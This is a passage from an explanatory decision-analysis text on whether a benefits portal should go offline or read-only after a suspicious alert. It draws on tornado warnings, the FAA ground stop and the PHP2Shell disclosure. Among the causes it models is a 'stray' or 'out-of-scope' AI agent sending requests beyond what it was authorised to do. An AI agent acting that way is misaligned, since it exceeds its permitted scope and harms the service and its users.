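Counting only the hostile operator, the probability threshold for going offline is 0.4/(0.8 × 5) = 0.10. Her estimate is nearly twice that, so closing the portal is better than leaving it open, even though an American intelligence analyst would call this explanation "very unlikely."

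Closing becomes better than read-only mode only when the expected loss passes 1.0 million. The hostile operator accounts for just 0.98 million, but the stray agent adds 0.22 million, which takes the total past that point. An owner who considered only people who meant harm would have chosen read-only mode.

The figure of 50 per cent for read-only mode is also an average over two possible intents. Suppose a hostile operator is equally likely to want money or records, and that either theft would cost 5 million. Read-only mode might prevent 90 per cent of the loss if the operator tries to redirect payments, and 10 per cent if it tries to copy records. The net gain from read-only mode would rise to 0.89 million if she knew that any hostile operator was after money, well above the 0.56 million from going offline, and would fall to 0.11 million if she knew that the target was the records.

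Her estimate of 80 per cent for going offline assumes that the engineers use the day to find and close the weakness. If they don't, an attacker can try again when the portal reopens, and the closure will only have delayed much of the loss.

### What belongs in the cost

A restriction can easily look cheaper than it is if an official counts only what her own department spends. Suppose the 0.4 million cost of going offline includes 0.1 million for overtime and extra telephone staff, 0.2 million in harm to claimants, and 0.1 million for the risk that something breaks when the portal restarts. Read-only mode costs the department 0.03 million and claimants 0.07 million. If the portal's owner counted only her department's spending, the extra cost of going offline would seem to be 0.07 million instead of 0.30 million. She would then close the portal whenever the expected loss was above 0.23 million,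 less than a quarter of the correct threshold.

This mistake is tempting because the people who order a closure rarely suffer from it. An official may expect more blame for one stolen database than for a closure that makes thousands of people lose a morning.

*The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* puts a dollar value on the time people spent under tornado warnings that the US National Weather Service issued county by county. Between 1996 and 2004, Americans spent an average of 234 million person-hours a year under these warnings, valued at 2.7 billion dollars, or about 11.50 dollars an hour. The figure is better read as an upper limit on the time they lost, because many of them presumably carried on with what they were doing. A county is much larger than the path of a tornado, and a warning for a smaller area takes up less of people's time, just as read-only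 mode disrupts less than a closure.

The same method gives the claimants' 0.2 million if 20,000 people a day used the portal and each lost an hour worth 10 euros. That average is reasonable for people who can come back the next day, but it understates the harm to someone who misses a deadline, gets no payment that month and can't pay the rent. If 100 people were in that position and each suffered harm worth 1,000 euros, the total would rise by 0.1 million.

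Both restrictions would cause this extra harm, since neither lets anyone submit a form. It would raise the switching point between doing nothing and read-only mode from 0.2 to 0.4 million, but would not change the one between read-only mode and going offline. The owner could avoid much of the harm by extending the deadlines.

The effects of a closure also tend to outlast it. The Paypers (2026) reported that the applications the European Commission took offline after the October intrusion included the systems for payslips, working hours and medical reimbursements, and that the disruption lasted ten days. Outlook India reported that on 19 November, four weeks after the intrusion was detected, a spokesperson could say only that most of the applications were back. The Commission has published no estimate of the harm to its staff, which those waiting for medical reimbursements would probably have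 considered greater than the cost of restoring a server.

### Restart failures and rushed patches

Engineers usually change something while a system is closed, and the change can itself cause damage. This risk became a public issue in November 2026, when a series of outages hit American air travel, banks, Microsoft services and the National Security Agency (NSA). Many people blamed rushed security patches, an explanation that no longer fits the largest of the outages but remains plausible, though unproven, for some of the others.

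The largest disruption began on 13 November at about 3.30 p.m. Eastern time, when radar and communications became unstable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude flights. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide until 8.15 p.m. (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, soon said that the FAA had been "putting patches into the system" and that new technology was overwhelming the old (Hindustan Times, *Overloaded network that grounded US flights*). A few days later, *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages* (Vicens and Anand, 2026) quoted experts who linked the disruption of travel, banking and office work to hurried security patching.

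On 1 December Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, gave Congress a different account. A technician from L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, had tried and failed to install a new router in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October. He tried again on 13 November without realising that the main fibre-optic line had a fault. When the router failed to configure itself, he "ultimately forced it through", which flooded a backup copper line with signals that spread across the network, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*.

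Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026) reported that L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router and asked the manufacturer to change its software. Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, told senators that the equipment was not defective. He blamed the contractor's configuration and inadequate monitoring, and said that L3Harris had not yet handed over its logs, according to AVweb's *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop*. The FAA and its contractor each have a reason to blame the other, and the FAA's analysis is still preliminary. None of these accounts involves a security patch, so the ground stop is not currently evidence that hurried patching does harm.

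The network disruption is good evidence of the risk in changing a live system. Senator Maria Cantwell asked why this installation had disrupted the whole network when 68 earlier ones had gone smoothly. Those successes didn't show that the risk was small, because even if one installation in 100 caused such a failure, the chance of completing 68 without one would be about even. Similarly, an owner who has restarted her portal dozens of times without trouble can't conclude that the risk is negligible.

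WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* reports that the FAA called the ground stop a precaution. Controllers had never lost radar or radio entirely. The order lasted less than five hours, but airlines cancelled some 12,000 flights that day and the disruption ran into the weekend, as Edwards (2026) reported in *FAA ground stop has exposed just how vulnerable US is to sabotage*. Counting only the hours the order was in force would therefore miss much of its cost. The decision may still have been right, since the loss it guarded against was a collision.

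The case for blaming patches is stronger for the outages at the banks and the NSA. In public, JPMorgan Chase blamed software errors for its outage on 16 November, and the NSA said that planned maintenance had slowed part of its networks, according to a Russian news report, *Банковские руководители и АНБ представили в Конгрессе объяснение массовых сбоев* (2026). But a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team told Forlini that botched patches contributed to both the NSA and the banking outages (*'A failure of implementation'*, 2026). Bank executives and the NSA had reportedly told Congress the same in private. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) repeats a congressional official's remark to the *Washington Sun* that organisations were pushing through more patches at once "than the system was designed for".

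The public and private explanations are compatible, since a bad patch is a software error and installing one is maintenance. But most of this evidence is second-hand, and no bank has published a technical account. The head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, called the JPMorgan outage "an isolated incident", while a person familiar with the matter said the office planned a closer examination.

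Whatever caused those outages, security teams are under pressure to install patches they haven't tested. Vicens and Anand cite figures from the security company Qualys showing that by 18 November Microsoft had dealt with more than 1,200 vulnerabilities that month, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that there isn't always time to test every update fully, because attackers can exploit the known flaws in the meantime. He compared a patch that causes an outage to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but better than a collapse.

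His comparison leaves open how likely the bridge is to collapse. The cost-loss rule can help by giving the probability above which acting is worthwhile. Suppose an untested patch has a 10 per cent chance of breaking the portal, which would cost 1 million euros, and a day of testing would remove this risk. Installing the patch immediately then has an expected cost of 100,000 euros. If an attack using the flaw would cost 5 million euros, skipping the test is worthwhile only when the chance of such an attack that day is above 2 per cent.

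Few flaws are that dangerous. Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck told Vicens and Anand that of 100,000 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, 1,363 were known to have been exploited. That is 1.4 per cent, counting exploitation anywhere in the world over most of a year. Some exploitation goes unnoticed, so the true share is higher, but the chance that attackers will use a randomly chosen flaw against a particular portal tomorrow must be far below 2 per cent. The chance is much higher for a flaw that attackers are already using against similar sites. A team that rushes every patch therefore takes on considerable risk for little protection. It would do better to skip testing only for the few flaws under active attack.

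Closing the portal makes that choice easier, because the engineers can test the patch while nobody outside can reach the flaw. The benefit disappears if they reopen the portal before they have finished because of complaints.

### False alarms and later warnings

A false alarm may also make people less willing to act on the next warning, which is often called the cry-wolf effect. Tornado warnings provide some of the best evidence, because forecasters issue many of them and can usually find out afterwards whether a tornado came. About 75 per cent of American tornado warnings are false alarms, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019). The equivalent figure for the portal's alert is 58 per cent.

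Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, looked for the effect in deaths and injuries. The false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that no tornado follows, varies across the United States. They used this variation in a regression on tornado casualties from 1986 onward to estimate how casualties change with the ratio when other measured factors are held constant.

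They found strong statistical evidence for the effect. Simmons later explained that a tornado is more likely to kill people where the false-alarm rate is above average than where it is below average, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. By then forecasters had adopted "a higher threshold for warning" and were missing more storms and giving people less notice, but Simmons saw merit in having fewer false alarms.

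Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States in four surveys and got a different result from the casualty study of ten years earlier. Neither the actual false-alarm ratio in a person's county nor the number of warnings issued there predicted whether that person took protective action. People's beliefs about the ratio did not correlate with the actual ratio, and those who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter.

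Simmons and Sutter measured the outcome that matters, but places with many false alarms may differ from other places in ways their model did not include. Lim and colleagues asked individuals about their own beliefs and behaviour, but people may not do in a storm what they report in a survey. Their results also make the earlier finding harder to explain. If people don't know how often their local warnings are false, the false-alarm ratio would probably have to influence them through others, such as employers or local broadcasters who no longer pass warnings on with any urgency.

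The evidence is therefore mixed, and applying it to a website requires a further inference. A closure works whether or not people believe the warning, because the portal is shut to everyone. But the government also needs people to act, and claimants who remember a pointless closure may ignore a message asking them to check their bank accounts. A minister who defended such a closure may also refuse to approve another.

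The owner's figure of 0.4 million leaves out the damage a false closure could do to later responses, and a small amount of such damage would change her decision. Going offline is ahead of read-only mode by only 0.06 million, and there is a 58 per cent chance that the alert is false. The lead would disappear if each false closure did about 105,000 euros' worth of damage to later responses, roughly 2 per cent of the loss from one successful attack. Putting the portal in read-only mode on a false alert would do some of the same damage, though probably less, since fewer people would notice.

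### When the figures are guesses

The owner has guessed almost all of these numbers, so it is partly fair to object that multiplying them only makes them look scientific. She has no record of a hundred similar mornings to consult, and an official who wanted to close the portal anyway could find figures to justify it.

An official who refuses to use figures is still guessing, however. If she leaves the portal open, she is acting as if the expected loss were below 0.2 million euros, and if she closes it, as if the loss were above 1.0 million. Stating the numbers lets other people challenge them and lets the owner test how wrong each one would have to be before she should choose differently. The table shows the value each figure would need, with the others unchanged, for read-only mode to become a better choice than going offline.

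| Figure | Her estimate | Read-only mode is better if the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a hostile operator | 0.20 | below 0.16 |
| Loss from a hostile operator | €5 million | below €4.0 million |
| Loss from a stray agent | €1 million | below about €0.1 million |
| Cost of going offline | €0.40 million | above €0.46 million |
| Cost of read-only mode | €0.10 million | below €0.04 million |
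| Loss prevented by going offline | 80% | below 75% |
| Loss prevented by read-only mode | 50% | above 55% |

She can stop worrying about her estimate of the loss from a stray agent, because her choice would be the same even if the loss were a fifth of that. Her estimates of how effective the two measures are deserve more attention, since an error of five or six percentage points in either would reverse the choice. Her engineers can probably improve those estimates within an hour by checking what an intruder could still reach in read-only mode.

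None of these changes would justify doing nothing, because the expected loss would have to fall from 1.20 million to below 0.2 million. Even if a hostile operator could do no damage, the expected loss of 0.22 million from a stray agent would be just enough to justify read-only mode. Her guesses are good enough for her to conclude that she should restrict the portal, but not to decide how much.

Choosing wrongly between closing the portal and making it read-only also costs less than one might expect. If the true expected loss were half her estimate, closing would still bring a net gain of 0.08 million, but read-only mode would bring 0.20 million, so closing would forgo 0.12 million. If the loss were twice her estimate, the net gains would be 1.52 million for closing and 1.10 million for read-only mode, so choosing read-only mode would forgo 0.42 million. An owner who thought the two errors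 equally likely would therefore have reason to lean towards closing.

Some of the figures can be estimated before an alert. The harm from a day offline depends on the portal and its users, and hardly at all on who is attacking it. The owner could have estimated it months earlier, with help from the people who answer the telephones and know on which days of the month an outage would be worst for claimants. An earlier estimate would also be harder to skew towards a decision that someone had already made.

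## Acting now or waiting for more evidence

The portal's owner has good reason to restrict the service, but going offline and switching to read-only mode are nearly equal by her figures. Her engineers offer to trace the requests, call AI developers and ask other departments what they have seen. They expect to know within hours which of the three explanations is true. She has to decide whether to wait for them and what to do with the portal in the meantime.

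### What an answer is worth

The value of information is how much better she can expect her decision to turn out if she learns the answer to a question first. To calculate it, she finds the best response to each possible answer, multiplies that response's net gain by the probability of the answer, and adds the results. She then subtracts what she could expect to gain without the answer.

Suppose the engineers could tell her the truth at once.

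| True explanation | Probability | Best response | Net gain (€ million) | Probability × gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile operator | 0.196 | Go offline | 3.6 | 0.71 |
| Out-of-scope agent | 0.221 | Go offline or read-only | 0.4 | 0.09 |
| Harmless cause | 0.583 | Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.00 | | | 0.80 |

Knowing the truth would raise her expected gain from 0.56 to 0.80 million euros, a difference of 0.23 million before rounding. All of the increase comes from the harmless case, because she would take the portal offline anyway if someone were attacking it. If the cause is harmless, knowing that would let her avoid a needless closure, which otherwise has a 58 per cent chance of happening and costs 0.4 million.

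Information is worth something to her only if it could change her decision, and learning what a hostile operator wants could change it. She thought money and records were equally likely targets, and read-only mode would bring 0.89 million if she knew the target was money. Learning the target would therefore be worth about 0.17 million, even if she still didn't know whether a hostile operator existed.

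### The price of waiting

Real tests take time, which an attacker can use. Suppose that the losses and the costs of restriction both build up evenly over 24 hours. If she leaves the portal open for t hours and then learns the truth, she benefits from the right response only for the rest of the day, which is worth 0.80 × (1 − t/24) million. If the test takes more than about 7 hours, this is less than the 0.56 million from going offline immediately without testing.

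But she doesn't have to leave the portal open while the engineers work. If the test takes 6 hours, she has four plans to compare.

| Plan | Net gain (€ million) |
|---|---|
| Go offline for the day without testing | 0.56 |
| Leave the portal open, test, then choose | 0.60 |
| Switch to read-only mode, test, then choose | 0.72 |
| Go offline, test, then lift or ease the restriction | 0.74 |

Going offline for the first quarter of the day brings 0.14 million, and choosing correctly for the rest of the day brings 0.60 million. An official who says she is "waiting for more evidence" usually means she is leaving things as they are, but the engineers can gather the same evidence with the portal closed.

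This result could change if every restriction carried a fixed cost, the same for an hour as for a day. An owner who goes offline first always pays that cost, while an owner who tests first pays it only if the test finds a threat, which happens 42 per cent of the time. Without the fixed cost, going offline first is better by 0.14 million. But it raises the chance of paying the fixed cost by 58 percentage points, so testing first is better if that cost is above about 0.24 million (0.14 divided by 0.58).

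Part of her estimate for a day offline is a fixed cost, because the 0.1 million she allowed for a failed restart doesn't depend on how long the portal is down. If she counts it that way, going offline first brings 0.69 million and waiting with the portal open brings 0.59 million. If switching read-only mode on and off is safe, it still brings 0.72 million and becomes the best option during the test.

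The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that losses build up evenly. A thief who finds a flaw may copy the whole database in ten minutes, so waiting six hours could expose nearly everything, while an intruder who needs days to find a way in does little damage on the first morning. The owner doesn't know which she is facing. A test that can give a wrong answer would also be worth less than a perfect one.

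### Choices that cannot be undone

Economists have studied the same problem in decisions about land. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* whether to develop a natural area of uncertain value that nobody could restore afterwards. Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. Both found that a planner who compares only average results will choose the irreversible option too often.

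Suppose a dam would be worth 20 million euros. The valley it would flood is worth either nothing or 36 million, with equal probability, and a survey will show which in a year. On average the valley is worth 18 million, so a planner who decides today will build. A planner who waits will build if the valley proves worthless and preserve it otherwise, for an average of 28 million. Waiting is therefore worth 8 million more, less whatever the dam would have earned in that year. This extra value comes from keeping a choice open until better information arrives, and economists call it option value (Arrow and Fisher call their version "quasi-option value").

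Option value usually favours restricting a service before investigating, because the owner can reopen a closed portal the same day but cannot recall stolen data. This is one reason a precaution may be right even if it later proves unnecessary.

But some of the harm from an outage is also permanent, even if the service is later restored. A claimant who can't use the portal may miss a rent payment and lose her home, and a hospital that closes its appointments page may delay a diagnosis. Extending deadlines and making emergency payments would allow the government to put right much of the harm from closing the portal.

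An irreversible loss can be small. Leaked e-mail addresses can't be made private again, but preventing the leak of a few would hardly justify stopping thousands of people's payments. The argument also depends on learning something in the meantime. If no survey were coming, the planner in the example would gain nothing by waiting. Similarly, an owner who closes her portal without investigating can't defend the closure as a way of keeping her options open.

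### When to stop gathering evidence

The engineers' test is convenient because it ends with a clear answer. Evidence usually arrives in pieces, and someone has to decide when there is enough. During the Second World War, inspectors testing batches of military supplies wasted effort if they kept going after the first few items were enough to judge the batch. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out a rule for when to stop and published it in 1945 in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*.

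Wald's inspector updates the likelihood ratio after each piece of evidence and continues only while it stays between two bounds:

β/(1 − α) < likelihood ratio < (1 − β)/α

Here α is the tolerated probability of acting on a harmless cause, and β is the tolerated probability of dismissing a real attack. The inspector treats the threat as real if the ratio rises above the upper bound and dismisses it if the ratio falls below the lower bound. The bounds are approximate because the last piece of evidence usually moves the ratio slightly past them.

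Suppose the owner tolerates a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and a 10 per cent chance of a missed attack. Her bounds are about 0.11 and 18. The morning's alert was 16 times as probable with a hostile operator as with a harmless cause. That ratio is just below the upper bound, so she should look further. If she finds that most of the requests targeted the bank account form, which is five times as probable with a hostile operator, the ratio rises to 80 and she can stop looking and act on the alert. If instead an engineer finds a matching entry in the log of an authorised security test, which is 200 times as probable with a harmless cause, the ratio falls to 0.08 and she can dismiss the alert.

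In 1948 Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no test with the same error rates needs less evidence on average than Wald's sequential test. Their proof assumes that each piece of evidence is independent of the others, but two alerts from the same faulty detector would not be independent. The proof also covers only two possible explanations, and the owner has three to consider.

The formula leaves out her priors and the cost of delay, so she must account for both when setting the bounds. Each hour of delay costs her an expected 33,000 euros with the portal open, but only about 10,000 with it offline. So once she has closed the portal, she can set the bounds further apart and require stronger evidence before she reopens it or decides to keep it closed.

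### The PHP flaws

In October 2026 two flaws in PHP, together known as PHP2Shell, forced thousands of organisations to make this decision on the same day. About 70 per cent of websites whose server-side language is known use PHP. An attacker could exploit either flaw to run code on a server without logging in. Both flaws scored 9.2 out of 10 for severity.

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes how a developer noticed in 2024 that PHP could corrupt its own data if it ran out of memory at the wrong moment. Nobody found a way to exploit the flaw, and every proposed repair had drawbacks, such as breaking older software. The security team worked by consensus, could not agree, and stopped and restarted the work for months. The foundation called the delay "a structural failure". In Wald's terms, the team was gathering evidence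 without having set bounds for when to stop.

AI tools then helped supply the missing evidence. The security company Calif began auditing PHP on 30 July 2026 under an OpenAI programme called Patch the Planet, and on 11 August one of its researchers reported a working attack with the same cause. OpenAI independently reported that cause the same day, and on 24 August another security company, Wiz, reported further ways to attack. Wiz said AI models had let its team build working exploits for several applications within hours, according to The Free Press Journal. But in Calif's case a human had decided where to look, security consultant Daniel Card said, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*.

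For the next ten weeks the PHP team and its partners kept the flaws secret while they prepared a fix. This was also a decision to wait, and option value supported it, because a flaw can't be made secret again once it is published. The danger was that someone else would find the flaws in the meantime. Two teams had reported the same cause on the same day, which suggested that this risk wasn't remote.

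### Twenty-three hours between leak and patch

News of the flaws leaked at about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, when their identifying numbers began to circulate on forums and social media. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* traced the numbers to a Hacker News post that gave the wrong severity and release date but no technical details. The PHP team brought the release of the fix forward by a day, to 14:00 UTC on 21 October. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) explained that the team did not release it at once because the distributors who supply PHP to most users were still packaging it. An immediate release would have shown attackers the flaws while many users had no easy way to fix them.

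More information leaked overnight. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* gives the times, based on the PHP Foundation's account and Fastly's own web traffic records.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 October, 15:00 | The identifying numbers begin to circulate |
| 19:30 | PHP announces the new release time |
| 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of its attack by mistake, then deletes it, but copies spread |
| 23:00 | Confidential advice to operators of critical infrastructure may have leaked |
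| 21 October, 03:59 | Fastly sees the first scanning tool named after the flaws |
| 07:41 | The software company Chainguard publishes images that contain the fix |
| 14:00 | Scheduled release of the fix |

The PHP team had reserved the right to release the fix sooner if details became public or evidence of active exploitation appeared. Setting such conditions in advance is good practice, for the same reason that Wald set his bounds before the inspection began. By the morning of 21 October, events had arguably met both conditions, since Chainguard's images let anyone compare the old code with the new. The team still released the fix at roughly the announced time. Some relevant evidence was not yet public, because Amazon did not report what its decoy servers had recorded until after the patch was out.

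### Advice to disconnect

Official advice was to consider disconnecting systems if they couldn't be secured quickly. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to find where they used PHP and update it as soon as they could. Those that couldn't apply temporary protections quickly "should consider taking the system offline until it can be fully mitigated", according to TechRadar's *Which major websites have been hit by the PHP security crisis?*. CERT-EU suggested isolating applications from the public internet where immediate patching wasn't feasible. Gulf News' *Government websites went offline after critical PHP flaws were disclosed* (2026) reported that the American NSA gave similar advice to organisations that couldn't update at once.

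The temporary protections were changes to PHP's settings, such as limiting the size of requests. They blocked some methods of attack but did not make a server safe, according to PHP's *News Archive* (2026). Until the afternoon of 21 October, an ordinary website owner who wanted full protection from an outside attacker had to disconnect the server.

Many organisations did disconnect, according to The Korea Times' *Govts, companies take websites offline over PHP vulnerabilities*. Finland shut down its government's public web services, although its state IT centre had identified no attempt to exploit the flaws. Germany's federal IT provider took down several sites, though it knew of no security incidents. In the Netherlands, the national cyber agency went offline and others followed, including the Port of Rotterdam, many hospitals and the five largest political parties. Japan's tax agency suspended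 its online service. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, took down several supporting systems.

The Belgian foreign ministry closed its sites after reports of attacks, while the country's cyber agency had recorded none on Belgian websites. Both could be true, since the reports may have come from abroad, but they show how little a ministry could learn about its own risk in the time available. Australia's signals intelligence agency took down the website that carried its guidance on the flaws, which protected the server but also removed the advice on the day people most needed it.

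A British minister said that 32 government services were offline. Another minister, Baroness Lloyd, told the House of Lords that the main effect on government services had come from the precautions, The National reported. As with Canada's recruitment portal, the disruption doesn't show that the precautions were a mistake.

### Conflicting reports of break-ins

Attempts to use the flaws began before the leak. Amazon's decoy servers recorded one on 17 October, from an address belonging to an anonymising service, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*. Amazon couldn't say how the sender had learned of the flaws. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the flaws were published, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes afterwards, hundreds of thousands within two hours,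 and eventually millions.

These counts don't measure how many attackers got in, or even how many senders were attackers. By midday on 22 October, Fastly had stored about 250,000 requests from tools named after the flaws. About a third were labelled as defensive checks. Anyone can write such a label, but these requests were small, harmless probes, consistent with the label.

Defenders also mistook other attacks for PHP2Shell. They had shared two patterns as signs of it, but when Fastly checked the matches from a one-hour period, 98.6 per cent for one pattern and 99.9 per cent for the other came from a campaign using an older, unrelated flaw. Successful attacks were even harder to detect, because PHP2Shell works by crashing or corrupting the process that handles a request, so a success and a failure can look the same from outside the server.

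Two well-known security companies reported break-ins and then withdrew the reports. Sophos said attackers had succeeded against one of its customers, but on 22 October it concluded that it had seen only scanning and failed attempts, according to ConsumerAffairs' *PHP security update*. On 23 October Palo Alto Networks linked an attack on a European government agency to the flaws. Two days later it said it could not confirm how the attackers got in, according to SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

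According to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026), the American cyber agency CISA added the flaws to its list of vulnerabilities known to be exploited on 26 October, and gave federal agencies until 29 October to deal with them. It named no victims. The best public evidence at that point came from Adel Karimi of the AI search company Perplexity, who had put decoy servers online and recorded 35 cases of attackers running commands on them. His results prove that the attack was possible outside a laboratory, but because he had configured the servers to make it easy, they give little indication of how often it would work against an ordinary site.

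It would probably have failed against most of them. Servers commonly place code at random positions in memory, and an attacker who guesses the position wrongly crashes the process. Yotam Perkal of Pluto Security thought this partly explained the lack of successful attacks, and said most publicly available exploits did not work reliably on real systems, according to TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026). He expected them to improve. The head of another security company, Trail of Bits, claimed to have an exploit that worked on standard configurations, but the company has not released it, so outsiders can't check the claim.

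Confirmed attacks on real targets followed. *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) describes campaigns against Check Point's security gateways, dating back to 30 October, in which attackers installed backdoors and destructive tools. Others attacked Palo Alto firewalls whose administrative pages were open to the internet. About three weeks after the patch, ITPro counted millions of attempts but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, mostly on those firewalls, and some experts had concluded that the threat was overblown. That conclusion may be premature, because confirmed compromises usually come to light weeks or months later, as Jamieson O'Reilly of the security company Dvuln noted in Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild*.

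A website owner who waited for proof would thus have remained exposed for days. The first reports of success were wrong, CISA's listing came five days after the patch, and the confirmed campaigns began later still. This evidence had little value for the decision on 21 October because it came too late to change that decision.

### What the closures bought

In the hours before the patch, closing a site gave its owner protection she could not get any other way. She also knew when the fix would arrive, so she knew when she could reopen. Suppose the benefits portal had run on PHP and its owner had closed it for the last 12 hours before the release. At her usual rate, that would have cost 0.2 million euros. If a break-in would have cost 5 million euros and the closure was certain to prevent it, closing was justified if the chance of a break-in in those hours was at least 4 per cent.

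In hindsight, the chance was almost certainly much lower. Elizabeth Barron, the director of the PHP Foundation, said nobody had reported exploitation before the fix came out, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* (2026). That is compatible with Amazon's evidence only if she meant successful exploitation. But an owner that night knew that Calif had filmed a working attack, that copies of the video were circulating, and that PHP had announced a critical release. An owner who thought there was a 10 per cent chance that attackers had a reliable exploit, and an even chance that they would reach her portal before the patch, would have put the risk at 5 per cent. Closing the portal would have been reasonable, though not obviously right.

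Closing the sites was easier to justify for those that people could do without for a day, such as the political parties' and the football association's, than for the tax service's. If closing a page of press releases for those 12 hours cost 5,000 euros, and a break-in would cost 500,000, a 1 per cent risk of a break-in would be enough to justify closing it. Hospital sites are harder to judge because they provide both visiting hours and test results.

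The patch made staying online more dangerous for anyone who hadn't installed it, because attackers could now study the fix to find the flaw. Attempts grew quickly, according to Cloudflare's figures. But the patch also gave owners a better remedy than closing their sites, so closing was now worthwhile mainly while they installed the update and checked that it had worked. An hour offline costs the portal about 17,000 euros, which a 0.3 per cent risk of a break-in would justify. Two closures seem to have been sensible. The Czech government took its website down three hours after the scheduled release to patch it, and the website of Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility was closed on 21 October and back online the next day.

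Some organisations needed longer. Don Smith of Sophos told the BBC that the immediate challenge was finding every copy of PHP, which can be hidden inside hosting platforms and other companies' products. PHP 8.1 and older versions no longer received regular updates, so their users depended on a supplier's fix or had to build one from code that the PHP team provided for a few of those versions. They could not know how long they would be closed.

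Staying closed for days is much harder to defend for a service as important as the portal. Each extra day of closure would be justified only if the risk of a break-in that day were at least 8 per cent. The internet-scanning company Censys found that 32.5 million PHP services were still running vulnerable versions nearly a week after the patch. If the handful of confirmed break-ins was ten, and only one in 10,000 had come to light, there would have been 100,000 break-ins, affecting 0.3 per cent of those services over several weeks. These services are only a rough comparison, because the version numbers are often wrong and a government portal attracts more determined attackers than an average website. Even so, the risk to the portal would have to be many times the average to reach 8 per cent in a single day.

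Closing early had another benefit that these figures don't include. A server that stayed online unpatched may already have exposed passwords or keys, and its owner should treat it as possibly compromised, as Howard Hughes of the security company LRQA told ITPro. An owner who disconnected on the evening of 20 October had fewer hours of traffic to investigate, but she still had to investigate because of the attempt on 17 October. Amazon advised people to check their records back to at least that date.

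The October patch also turned out to be incomplete. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that PHP repaired it on 19 November, in a release that fixed 18 more flaws, seven of them critical. Attackers could exploit the new flaws only on servers with unusual settings. If the portal's owner had kept it offline until the patch was complete, the closure would have lasted 29 days and cost 11.6 million euros, more than twice the loss from the break-in she feared.

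## Deciding when the probabilities themselves are in doubt

The portal's owner has been using a prior of 0.02 for a hostile operator. Suppose she asks her colleagues to justify that figure and they can't. Her security staff think the prior should be about 0.005, or one morning in 200. The national cyber agency, which sees other departments' logs, thinks it is closer to 0.05, or one morning in 20. Both have reasons for their estimates, but neither has the records to prove the other wrong.

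This is ambiguity, meaning that one can defend a range of probabilities but no single one. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, calls it "bounded uncertainty", to distinguish it from cases in which people can't give even a range. He borrows an extreme case from the philosopher Jon Elster. A political scientist might, if pressed, give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on it. The portal is an easier problem because its owner can at least rule out some priors.

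### What a range can settle

She applies Bayes' rule at each end of the range. The prior for a stray agent stays at 0.03, and the harmless share makes up the rest.

| | Hostile prior 0.005 | Hostile prior 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior for a hostile operator | 0.057 | 0.385 |
| Posterior for a stray agent | 0.256 | 0.173 |
| Posterior for a harmless cause | 0.687 | 0.442 |
| Expected loss if she does nothing (€ million) | 0.54 | 2.10 |

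As before, going offline is better than read-only mode when the expected loss exceeds 1.0 million. So she should switch to read-only mode if her staff are right, or take the portal offline if the agency is right.

Doing nothing is not the best response under any prior in the range. *Objective and Subjective Rationality*, a paper in decision theory, calls it "objectively rational" to choose one option over another only if the first option's expected result is at least as good under every prior in the set. Read-only mode meets that condition when compared with doing nothing, so the staff and the agency can agree to restrict the portal immediately and argue about the prior afterwards.

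The choice between read-only mode and going offline changes when the prior is about 0.015, or three mornings in 200, so the owner only needs to know whether the prior is above or below that figure. Sunstein recommends this kind of break-even analysis to regulators who have a range of estimates and no way to choose among them. If a safety rule costs 100 million dollars and its benefits are between 150 million and 5 billion, regulators can adopt it without a more precise estimate, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost.

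The portal's records might settle the matter. If hostile operators came on 1.5 per cent of mornings, the chance of 200 mornings in a row without one would be only about 5 per cent. But the detector misses one hostile operator in five, so some mornings that look clean may not have been, and a quiet year is weak evidence about a week in which criminals have a new tool. Suppose the records don't settle it, and she has to choose today.

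### Three rules for choosing within the range

Under the maximin rule, a decision-maker chooses the response whose worst outcome is least bad, without using probabilities. Whichever response she chooses for the portal, the worst outcome occurs if the operator is hostile. The total cost, including that of the measure itself, would then be 5 million euros if she did nothing, 2.6 million in read-only mode and 1.4 million offline. Under maximin, she would therefore take the portal offline.

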